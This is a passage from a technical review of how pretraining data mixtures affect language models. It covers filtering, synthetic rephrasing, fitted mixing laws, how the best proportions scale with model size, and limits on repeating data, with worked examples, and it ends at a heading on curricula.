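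The speed-up is also relative to unfiltered web pages. Rewriting a page in clean prose removes much of its noise, as a filter would, so filtering alone might have produced some of the gain. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) offers a comparison with better natural text, using 1.5-billion-parameter Portuguese models trained on about 46 billion tokens. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, educational text alone gave 37.7%, and educational text plus machine-written text gave 39.0%. This gain is modest and comes from a single benchmark.

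A larger model did not always write better training data. Kang and colleagues had models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training data than the smallest one. The largest model's question-and-answer rewrites were no better for training than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

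Textbook chapters did harm when they made up most of the mixture or when the run was short. Their advantage at a one-third share also seemed to shrink in larger models trained on a fixed 50 billion tokens. Vocabulary may be one reason, since some words and symbols common in the test text were rare or absent in parts of the training data, and the loss on them was high. But variety alone does not explain the results. Unfiltered web pages had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text most closely, yet mixtures with rephrased text did better.

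Kang and colleagues consider the results for machine-written textbooks consistent with model collapse. But every run with more textbook text also had less web text, and the loss of web text could produce the same pattern. When textbooks made up a third of the training data, they eventually helped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any amount of machine-written text is harmful. The experiments did not test what happens when models train on one another's output for many generations.

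### Removing text instead of adding it

Another way to test the value of poor text is to filter it out. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that the choice of filters and sources had effects that fine-tuning could reduce but not eliminate. It also found that removing text involves trade-offs. For example, developers may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that recognises it better.

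At ordinary training budgets, filtering usually raises benchmark scores. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size. The usual method trains a classifier to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keeps the pages that look most like the trusted collection. To study the drawbacks of this method, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections, each large enough that no text was repeated.

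Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on easy science questions. But with four of the five trusted collections, the loss on the trusted collection itself first fell and then rose. With two of them, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the trusted text than no filtering at all. The classifier causes this because it ranks a document by a ratio:

score rises with (frequency in the trusted collection) / (frequency on the web)

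Suppose discussions of everyday topics make up 10% of both the trusted collection and the web, while formal explanations make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. The ratio of trusted share to web share is 1 for the discussions and 10 for the explanations, so a strict filter removes the discussions, even though they are ten times as common as the explanations in the collection it is supposed to imitate. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one trusted collection into tenths by score. As filtering became stricter, the model's loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The benchmarks resemble the highest-scoring text, so they don't reveal the higher loss on the lowest-scoring text.

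Removing a whole source can reveal a similar dependence. In *MixtureVitae* (2025), a model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 0.47 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The score dropped to 0.03 without instruction and mathematics data, and to 0.41 without web text, even though web text seems much less relevant to the test. The model apparently learned something from the web text that the rest of the mixture did not supply. If the web text had only taken up space, removing it should have raised the score, because more relevant data would have filled the gap.

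Some developers instead test sources by adding them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluating each candidate for mid-training in small runs on half new data and half established mixture. A share that large makes bad interactions easy to spot, but it also displaces half of the established mixture, so a source that fails at 50% could still be useful at 5%.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the strongest case against filtering. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models on each version for as long as it took to get the best result. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. For models with at least 330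 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss, and larger models reached that point sooner.

This happened only because good text ran short. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, so a long run had to either repeat them many times or add poorer text. Developers with plenty of good text do not face that choice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their full collection of 240 trillion tokens could beat a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 times the compute needed to train a one-trillion-parameter model on the whole collection once.

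### When poor text does more than take up space

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of artificial junk to their sample: random strings of letters, and new web pages with their words in random order. Both raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model, whatever the amount. In larger models, the harm from random strings nearly disappeared, and shuffled pages became useful. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they amounted to eight times the original sample. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, and a model without the extra pages had by then gone through the same text about 16 times.

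Average loss is a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts, so these results do not contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's. Junk is most likely to interfere when it looks like the useful text and keeps presenting new facts, and the harm then falls mainly on facts the model has seen at most a few hundred times. Junk that a sufficiently large model can recognise does little harm beyond using up training tokens. A finished model is more vulnerable if it is trained further on nothing but poor text, especially at a high learning rate. Mohri and colleagues suggest that false statements written exactly like good text could do real harm, but they did not find large amounts of such text in Common Crawl.

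## Formulas that predict the effect of mixing proportions

Most of the experiments so far changed the share of one corpus at a time. But a developer with seven corpora can divide a token budget among them in 8,008 ways, even in steps of ten percentage points, which is too many to train a model on each. A mixing law is a formula that predicts the loss on each corpus from the shares, so a few dozen small runs can replace thousands.

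### From small runs to a mixture

Developers first train small models that differ only in their mixture, and measure each model's loss on held-out text from every corpus. For each corpus, they then fit a formula that predicts this loss from the mixture's proportions. Finally, they weight each predicted loss by how much that corpus matters to them, and have a computer search for the proportions with the lowest weighted total.

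The small runs need to cover a wide range of mixtures, because a law fitted only to similar mixtures predicts different ones poorly. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) used an even grid in which every corpus had at least a tenth of the tokens. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from the largest share each corpus had enough text to fill and repeatedly halved it.

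### The exponential law

The law that Ye and colleagues proposed for the loss on corpus i is

loss on corpus i = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁h₁ + tᵢ₂h₂ + … + tᵢₙhₙ)

Here hⱼ is corpus j's share of the training mixture. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. Each tᵢⱼ describes how the share of corpus j affects the loss on corpus i. The coefficients hold for only one model size and one token budget.

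The formula came from a pilot experiment with web pages and GitHub code. The team trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, in which the share of code ranged from 25% to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either corpus, the logarithm of the remainder was linear in that corpus's share, so every extra ten percentage points reduced the remainder by the same fraction. The team rejected a power law, the usual form in scaling laws, because it predicts an infinite loss on any corpus missing from the mixture, whereas real models learn something about a missing corpus from the others.

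They then added books, trained models on 32 mixtures of the three corpora, fitted the law to 24 of them and predicted the other eight:

| Corpus | Average error of the law | Average error of a guess halfway between the highest and lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.037 | 0.876 |
| Books | 0.007 | 0.133 |
| Web pages | 0.008 | 0.105 |

A formula with a separate exponential for each corpus predicted about as well but needed more coefficients. Ye and colleagues point out that many formulas would predict well, since each corpus's share always lies between zero and one and a new mixture usually falls among those already tried. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the coefficients describe how the corpora affect one another.

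### A worked example

Suppose a team fits the law to mixtures of prose and code and gets these invented coefficients, where "prose" and "code" on the right stand for the two shares:

loss on prose = 2.6 + 0.6 × exp(−1.5 × prose + 0.3 × code)

loss on code = 1.0 + 1.5 × exp(−0.5 × prose − 2.5 × code)

| Share of code | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.73 | 1.91 | 2.32 |
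| 25% | 2.81 | 1.55 | 2.18 |
| 50% | 2.93 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| 75% | 3.12 | 1.20 | 2.16 |
| 100% | 3.41 | 1.12 | 2.27 |

If the team cares equally about both losses, the best mixture is about 53% code, though anything near half is almost as good.

The sign of a coefficient seems to show whether one kind of text helps or harms another. For example, prose seems to help code because its coefficient in the formula for code is −0.5, while code seems to harm prose because its coefficient in the formula for prose is +0.3. Ye and colleagues interpret their coefficients this way. Across five broad parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, they report that most pairs barely affect each other, that dialogue helps with internet text, and that symbolic text (code and mathematics exercises) conflicts with prose.

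The signs cannot support this reading. Because the shares add up to one, adding the same number a to every t adds exactly a to the exponent, which multiplies the exponential by e^a. Dividing k by e^a cancels the change. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from both coefficients in the formula for prose gives

loss on prose = 2.6 + 0.99 × exp(−2.0 × prose − 0.2 × code)

For every row of the table, this formula predicts the same loss on prose as the other version, but code now has a negative coefficient and seems to help. No amount of data from such runs could distinguish the two versions. Which one the team gets may depend on the starting values of the fit or on a penalty on large coefficients.

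The difference between the two coefficients is 1.8 in both versions, which means that if code replaces ten percentage points of prose, the part of the prose loss that depends on the mixture grows by about 20%. With a third corpus, the differences between coefficients would also show whether code or the third corpus is the better substitute for prose. The runs used a fixed budget, so adding code always meant removing prose, and no two runs compared the same amount of prose with and without code. The law can therefore predict how much worse a model gets at prose when code replaces some of it, but not how much of the decline is due to displacement and how much to interference.

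When a team trains an existing model further, the starting model serves as the missing reference point. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model on four mixtures of Python code and the Pile, its original corpus. They used the law to predict what share of Python would leave the loss on the Pile unchanged, and a run with that share confirmed the prediction.

### Adding model size and training length

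Shukor and colleagues put the mixture, the model size N and the number of training tokens D into one formula:

loss = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + … + Cₙhₙ^γₙ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a constant. Each C describes how much a corpus contributes to lowering the loss, and each γ describes how that contribution grows with the corpus's share of the mixture. When C is positive and γ is below one, the first few percent of the mixture given to a corpus matter most. The last two terms are the usual ones for limited model size and data. Because the mixture has its own term, this formula gives the same best mixture at every scale. A joint version lets A and B depend on the shares as well, so the best mixture can change with scale.

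The paper does not say that every C and γ must be positive. If they had to be, every corpus could only enlarge the sum under the fraction, and the law might seem to rule out harm by construction. One of the paper's fits gave Wikipedia a weight of zero in the best mixture. A negative C could produce this result, but so could a C close to zero or a γ of one or more.

Positive coefficients would not rule out harm anyway. Take an invented law for prose in which the mixture term is 1 / (5 × prose + 1 × code) and the data term is 2 / D^0.3, with D in billions of tokens. The next table starts from prose alone and adds 43% as much code, without removing any prose:

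| Tokens of prose | Change in mixture term | Change in data term | Change in loss on prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | +0.063 | −0.102 | −0.039 |
| 100 billion | +0.063 | −0.051 | +0.012 |
| 1,000 billion | +0.063 | −0.026 | +0.038 |

Code helps when prose is scarce and interferes when prose is plentiful. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added other languages to a target language. Unlike the exponential law for a single budget, this law can therefore predict interference, but that prediction follows partly from the law's form. The mixture term depends only on the shares, so it doesn't shrink as the model or the amount of training grows. The law thus predicts that 30% code would make even an infinitely large model with infinite training worse at prose. If corpora mainly compete for capacity, as in Dai and Zheng's theory, interference should be weaker in a larger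 model. The law's predictions of interference need to be checked against runs that keep the amount of prose constant.

### Accuracy on unseen mixtures

Shukor and colleagues compared the two laws on 200-million-parameter models trained on 8 billion tokens from four corpora. They used 25 mixtures to fit the laws and 59 to test them. Dai and Zheng included both laws when they tested their own theory on 17 corpora:

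| Test | Exponential law, average error | Law of Shukor and colleagues, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 corpora | 0.21% to 0.44%, depending on the corpus | 0.12% to 0.19% |
| 17 corpora | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The exponential law may have done better on the 17 corpora than this suggests. Dai and Zheng also list absolute errors. For four of the six methods they tested, the ratio of absolute error to percentage error is roughly the same. The ratios for the other two, the exponential law and a formula called BiMix, differ from it in opposite directions, as if their entries in one column had been swapped. If the percentages were swapped, the exponential law's error was 3.0%.

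A law that fits well can still lead to a poor mixture. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the exponential law to 160-million-parameter models in six settings with two, three or seven corpora. The law explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average. But with only ten runs allowed for finding a mixture, the mixtures derived from the law did better than equal shares in four settings and worse in two. The worst result was with seven corpora, where average perplexity was 28.1, compared with 26.4 for equal shares.

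Chen and colleagues suspect that ten runs were too few. With seven corpora, the formula for each loss has nine coefficients. One is redundant, for the reason shown above, so a fit needs at least eight runs, and ten leave little room to average out noise. Searching for the lowest predicted loss adds to the problem, because it favours mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates. Shukor and colleagues needed about ten mixtures for accurate predictions with three or four corpora and about 20 with six or eight.

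With enough runs, the recommended mixtures can be much better than the defaults. Ye and colleagues used 20 mixtures, along with separate formulas for model size and training length, to choose proportions for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama. The new mixture cut Common Crawl web pages from 67% to 12.5% and raised arXiv papers from 2.5% to 25%. The model matched the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the training steps. However, they measured loss on the Pile, which the default mixture was not designed for, so part of the gain probably came from matching the test text more closely.

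The choice of target matters just as much. Shukor and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on four mixtures of the same seven corpora and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Mixture | Wikipedia's share | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to corpus size | 3.8% | 25% |
| Equal shares | 14.3% | 30% |
| Lowest predicted average loss on the seven corpora | 17.0% | 32% |
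| Lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes | 1.0% | 37% |

OpenHermes is a small, high-quality dataset that developers use to prepare models for users, and it was not one of the seven corpora. The fit for OpenHermes gave Wikipedia a weight of zero, which the team raised to 1%. The best share for the same corpus can thus be the third-largest in a mixture or almost zero, depending on which loss the developer uses the law to minimise.

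### Estimates from public models

Instead of training new models for their fit, Hamidieh and colleagues used 52 public ones, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters and published mixtures. They sorted the training text into eight kinds. For each of 11 benchmarks, they fitted a law in which the kind of text changes how quickly more data lowers the loss:

data term = B / (D^β × (h₁D)^(γ₁h₁) × (h₂D)^(γ₂h₂) × …)

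If the shares stay the same, doubling the tokens divides this term by 2 to the power β + γ₁h₁ + γ₂h₂ + …. Text with a positive γ makes the loss fall faster than the usual rate β, and text with a negative γ makes it fall more slowly. These are the estimates for HumanEval (programming), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and IFEval (following instructions):

| Training text | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
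|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Web pages | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

The coefficient for the effect of mathematics on programming is almost three times the coefficient for code. Mathematics never made up more than a few percent of any of these models' training text, so its coefficient describes the effect of small amounts and may not hold for large ones.

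The signs of the γ coefficients again depend on a choice of reference. Adding a constant to every γ and subtracting it from β changes the predictions only through a term for how evenly the mixture is spread. Without a constraint, the fit could make β negative and attribute the benefit of more data to the γ coefficients. Hamidieh and colleagues prevent this by penalising differences between β and the value they get when they ignore the mixture. A negative γ therefore means slower progress than that reference rate, not harm.

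### Pairs of sources

A second version of the law adds a term for each pair of sources, which has the effect of adding or removing training tokens. The term's size depends on the scarcer of the two sources, and it is zero if either is missing. The largest estimates were +2.55 for code with science, +2.40 for code with mathematics, and +2.39 for questions and answers with web pages. The clearest negative estimate was for mathematics with books.

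These pair estimates apply to all benchmarks, but the law multiplies each estimate by the sum of the two sources' γ values on the given benchmark. A pair with a positive estimate therefore helps only where that sum is positive, and does harm where it is negative. Similarity of topic does not explain the pattern. When the team compared the average content of each kind of text, web pages and books were more alike than code and mathematics, yet they showed no pair effect.

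However, the evidence that pairs matter is weak. Adding the pair terms raised the median share of variation that the law explained in held-out models from 90.6% to 91.2%, but lowered the mean from 90.6% to 90.3%.

### A test on predicted best and worst mixtures

To test the single-source estimates, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models on the mixtures that the law predicted to be best and worst for each of the three benchmarks. Each mixture gave 50% to one source, 40% to another and 2% to each of the remaining five. For programming, the predicted best mixture was mostly mathematics and code, and the worst was mostly books and encyclopedias. The table gives the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte:

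| Benchmark | Parameters | Predicted best | Equal shares | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six cases, but equal shares fell between them in only three. For example, equal shares did worse than the predicted worst mixture for the larger model on GSM8K, and better than the predicted best mixture for the smaller model on IFEval.

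Choosing between extremes is also an easy test, since few developers would need a formula to prefer mathematics and code over books and encyclopedias for a programming model. A harder test would use the law to rank mixtures that a developer might seriously consider. The experiment did not test the pair estimates, because the team chose the mixtures using the single-source law.

### What public models cannot reveal

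The 52 models' training mixtures vary much less than the number of models suggests. All the models trained on the Pile share essentially one mixture, and most of the others trained mainly on web pages. Two factors account for 95% of the variation among the mixtures. One is mostly the share of code, and the other combines the shares of books, science and legal text, which tend to rise and fall together.

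The checks on accuracy have the same weakness. The team repeatedly fitted the law to four-fifths of the models and predicted the rest, but the fitted group usually included models of other sizes trained on the same mixture as a held-out model. Under this test, the exponential law with added terms for size and tokens did about as well as the single-source law at the median, explaining 91.0% of the variation. On its weakest benchmark it explained only 55%, compared with 87% for the single-source law.

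The estimates were fairly stable when the team refitted the law to the 28 models with at least a billion parameters. All 13 of the largest coefficients kept their signs, although the one for science text on a test of science questions shrank from −0.54 to −0.18. This rules out some flukes, but it cannot separate the effects of sources that vary together in both sets of models. If models trained on more books, science and legal text improve more slowly at programming, the data alone cannot show which of the three is responsible. How much of the effect the law assigns to each then depends partly on the penalties that Hamidieh and colleagues place on large coefficients.

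## How the best proportions change with model size, training length and repetition

Developers fit mixing laws to small models to choose data proportions for a large one. This saves money only if the best mixture stays the same as training scales up, or changes in a way they can predict.

Two influential methods rely on the best proportions staying the same as models grow. DoReMi, from 2023, trains a small proxy model, gives more weight to the corpora that are difficult for the proxy, and uses the resulting proportions for the large model. RegMix, from 2024, trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Chen and colleagues state that searching on a proxy assumes mixtures will rank largely the same in the large model. In practice only the top of the ranking matters, because a developer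 trains the large model on one mixture. But there are reasons to doubt that even the top stays the same. One is that a corpus must make up a larger share of the training data before a smaller model memorises its rare facts.

### Longer training favours corpora that keep helping

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, found that the ranking of data mixtures can reverse when training gets longer. They optimised one mixture for 300 million tokens and another for 1.2 billion, then trained a 774-million-parameter model on each mixture at both lengths. Each mixture performed better than the other at the length it was optimised for.

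Their explanation is that corpora run out of usefulness at different rates. Suppose the loss, apart from a constant, is

1/a + 3/b^(1/3)

where a and b are the billions of tokens from corpora A and B. At the best division, one more token from either corpus lowers the loss equally. The gain is 1/a² for A and 1/b^(4/3) for B, so a must equal b^(2/3):

| Total tokens | From A | From B | Best share of A |
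|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 50% |
| 12 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 33% |
| 80 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion | 20% |
| 576 billion | 64 billion | 512 billion | 11% |

Each row has four times as many tokens from A and eight times as many from B as the row above. Kang and colleagues prove that the best mixtures follow this kind of pattern whenever the loss is a sum of terms like these. In that case, finding the best mixture at two small budgets is enough to calculate it for a larger one.

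In their experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers behaved like A and Common Crawl behaved like B. The extrapolated mixture lowered perplexity 28% faster than any alternative they tried. However, their longest runs used only 10 billion tokens, and the swap came from changing the length of training while model size stayed fixed. The adaptive scheduler in Rubin's code experiments failed partly because its planning horizon was also short.

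### Larger models favour knowledge

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, built model size into the formula. Their law, CAMEL, starts from the same competition for capacity as Dai and Zheng's theory. The resulting formula is

loss = C + K₁ / (s₁^α₁ × M^β₁) + K₂ / (s₂^α₂ × M^β₂) + …

M is the model's size. Each s is the share of an underlying kind of text, such as factual recall or reasoning, which the fit infers from the corpora. In the earlier example with 100 units of capacity, α would be ½ and β would be 1.

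The best mixture changes with model size only if the β values differ, because with equal values a larger model would shrink every term by the same factor. Terms with a smaller β shrink more slowly and make up more of the remaining loss, so the text that reduces them deserves a larger share. The team saw such a difference when it trained three sizes of model on mathematics and knowledge texts, such as textbooks. Going from the smallest model to the largest lowered the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much as going from the smallest to the middle one, compared with only 2.4 times for mathematics. The loss on knowledge thus had more room to fall at large sizes, and the share of knowledge texts in CAMEL's best mixtures rises with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code fall.

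The derivation weakly supports this shift, because it assumes that the rates of improvement are nearly equal and drops terms about as large as the effect of the differences between those rates. The case for CAMEL therefore depends on how well it predicts.

To test that, the team fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion stored parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token. It then chose a mixture for a model with 55 billion stored and 1.2 billion active. The mixtures differed only in the last 20 billion tokens of training, so the results apply to mid-training rather than a whole run. In the runs used for fitting, each mixture raised or lowered one of five corpora by a fifth of its usual share. These are the large model's average scores on seven benchmarks, weighted for balanced ability:

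| How the team chose the mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| By hand | 49.6% |
| Best on small models, reused unchanged | 51.4% |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues | 51.9% |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 52.6% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% |

The reused small-model mixture scored 1.8 points lower than CAMEL but 1.8 points higher than the hand-made mixture, so a mixture from small models can be a decent choice even when it isn't the best one. CAMEL's lead over the law of Shukor and colleagues is much less certain, because most of it comes from solving five more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

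Li and colleagues also report that CAMEL needed less than half the compute of earlier methods to find a good mixture. Some of that difference may come from the model sizes they chose for the runs. They concentrated CAMEL's runs on the smallest and largest of the fitted models, which reduced its prediction error, but spread the other methods' runs evenly across sizes.

### Searching without training a model for each mixture

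Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, introduced DeMix, a method for imitating full-sized models with little compute. It starts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on general text, makes seven copies, and trains each one further on a different candidate dataset, mixed half and half with general text. To imitate training on a mixture of 60% one dataset and 40% another, it averages the parameters of the two copies trained on those datasets, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

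The average is a reasonable substitute because the additional training changes the parameters by only about 10% on the team's measure, and changes that small are roughly additive. Once the seven copies exist, testing another mixture requires only a round of benchmarks, which takes as much computing time as training on 13 million tokens.

The team checked the imitations against 96 real models, each trained on 50 billion tokens of a random mixture. The table gives rank correlations between the proxies' scores and the real models' scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

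| Proxies | Total training tokens | General ability | Code | Mathematics | Average | Average for the best quarter of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 trained on 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 112 merged from seven trained on 30 billion each | 211 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

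Merging ranks mixtures about as well as ordinary proxies that use six times as much compute. This is the best evidence that a search using little compute can work, particularly for mathematics and code. The rankings for general ability are worse, but they matter less because equal shares, a hand-made mixture and RegMix's choices all produced models that scored between 58% and 59% on the general tests, while their mathematics scores ranged from about 10% to 15%.

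More worryingly, the last column shows that within the best quarter of mixtures, the merged models' ranking for general ability was unrelated to the real one. DeMix is therefore better at ruling out poor mixtures than at choosing among good ones. The check also used only one model size, so it shows that rankings can hold under longer training, but not whether they hold for a larger model.

### When a corpus is too small

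Scarcity is another reason for the best mixture to change, because giving a small corpus a larger share means more passes over the same text. At a fixed share, a run 16 times longer makes 16 times as many passes. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead short experiments. The study mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with ordinary web pages, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best share was 100%, which meant only two passes. The same share in the full run would have meant 32.

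The remedy is to shrink the corpus along with the run. When the team used only a sixteenth of WikiText in the short run, the number of passes matched that of the full run, and the recommended share came within 10 percentage points of the best one. This failed for a 30-million-parameter model, which did best with about 24 passes in the full run. A sixteenth of the corpus gave it too little distinct text to learn from.

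### How many passes help

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, repeated only a scarce corpus, such as German, French, Swahili or mathematics, and kept supplying fresh general text alongside it. In more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of passes over the scarce corpus reached 15 to 20. The fresh text seems to delay overfitting, in which a model memorises the repeated text and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. An older rule of thumb, that about four passes over a corpus are nearly as good as fresh text, comes from work by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who repeated the entire training set.

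The best number of passes over the German data varied less between models than its best share of the training data did. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes.

Sedova and colleagues propose a law that discounts repeated tokens. If the corpus has U tokens and the model sees them r times, they count as

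effective tokens = U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. After many passes, the scarce corpus is worth at most 1 + r₁ times its size in fresh tokens. The law multiplies the effective tokens by τ, the value of a fresh token from the scarce corpus relative to a general one, and adds the general tokens. The loss falls as a power of this total, with a small penalty added that grows with the scarce corpus's share.

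Suppose a developer has a 2-billion-token corpus of medical text and a budget of 400 billion tokens. The value of r₁ has to come from a fit, so the next table uses two assumed values:

| Share | Passes | Medical tokens seen | Effective tokens if r₁ = 5 | Effective tokens if r₁ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 5% | 10 | 20 billion | 10.3 billion | 15.5 billion |
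| 10% | 20 | 40 billion | 11.8 billion | 23.5 billion |

At a 1% share, repeated tokens are almost as good as fresh ones. Leaving aside the penalty, raising the share helps if a fresh medical token is worth at least 1.2 general tokens. At 5%, it must be worth at least 1.8 general tokens with the higher r₁ or six with the lower one. At 10%, those thresholds rise to 3.5 and 45, respectively. If r₁ is 5, doubling the share from 5% to 10% replaces 20 billion tokens of general text with the equivalent of only 1.4 billion fresh medical tokens. That could still be worthwhile for a developer who cares only about medical text, but probably not for a general-purpose model.

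The discount made the law's recommendations much better. In the median case, the best mixture would have reached the same loss as the recommended one with 26% fewer training tokens. For a similar formula that counted repeated tokens as fresh, the figure was 88%. But the law cannot reproduce overfitting during a run. If the share is fixed, its predicted loss only falls as training continues, whereas the real loss eventually rose in runs with heavy repetition. Sedova and colleagues also leave open whether the fitted values hold for models with several billion parameters, which is the size a developer would probably train on 400 billion tokens.

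### Why other studies recommend fewer passes

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that about five passes were best for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Each corpus made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens before repetition, so five passes filled between an eighth and half of the mixture. In Sedova and colleagues' experiments, the smallest corpora were only about a thousandth of the run, and larger corpora needed fewer passes. Corpus size probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, although Li and colleagues found that it made almost no difference within their own range.

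The studies also seem to disagree about model size, mainly because they hold different things constant. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) kept a 100-million-token corpus at 80% of the mixture, so more passes meant longer training. On a corpus of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat eight in a 50-million-parameter model. In a 520-million-parameter model, eight passes beat 16 in all 12 pairs of runs, by about 0.5 in loss, a large margin, even though training was half as long. A larger model memorises a fixed corpus sooner. Li and colleagues instead increased the training tokens and the corpus in proportion to model size, and the best number of passes then rose slightly. A proxy trained on as many tokens per parameter as the large model should therefore give a fairly safe estimate.

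### Repeating the best text or accepting worse text

Developers can also avoid repetition by lowering their standards. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, sorted web pages into six levels of quality and modelled training as the gathering of information from each:

information from one level = density × distinct tokens × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

R is the number of passes, K is the total number of training tokens, and density is higher for better text. As in Sedova and colleagues' law, each pass adds less than the one before. Here λ grows with model size, so a larger model exhausts a text in fewer passes. The loss depends only on the total information from all levels.

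The team used the law to calculate the best recipes for a supply of 500 billion tokens, of which the top 5% by quality makes up 25 billion. The number of passes follows from the share:

| Model size | Training tokens | Best share of the top 5% | Passes over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,000 billion | 50% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 7 |
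| 7 billion | 1,000 billion | 40% | 16 |

Longer training lowers the best share of top-level text but raises the best number of passes over it. A developer who keeps either one fixed as training gets longer would therefore get the other wrong. The larger model does better with a smaller share of top-level text and more text from the levels below.

These recipes are predictions, but the law has predicted losses accurately. Liu and colleagues fitted it to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of new runs, with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, to within 0.15% on average. Ranking recipes is harder than predicting their losses, because the losses are close together. On 25 new recipes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.76. The team tested only one calculated recipe, for a 2.5-billion-parameter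 model, and it beat the standard recipes they compared it with.

Sedova and colleagues measured the same trade-off directly in a model with about 100 million parameters. After 30 billion training tokens, the top 1% of web pages (only 26 million tokens) gave a loss of 2.80 on a trusted collection when used at its best share of the training mix. A much larger set from the rest of the top 10% gave a lower loss, 2.33, but only because it contained more text. When the team cut the sets to equal size, the strictest selection gave the lowest loss. With ten times as much text at every quality level, a stricter selection gave a lower loss throughout the run.

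## Sorting data within a training run

Mixing formulas predict the same loss for a given set of tokens regardless of their order. Developers usually shuffle their documents, which keeps the mixture roughly constant during a run. A curriculum is a data schedule that instead sorts individual documents by a score such as quality or difficulty. The model trains on the same text either way, so any difference in the result comes from the order.

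### Why order matters

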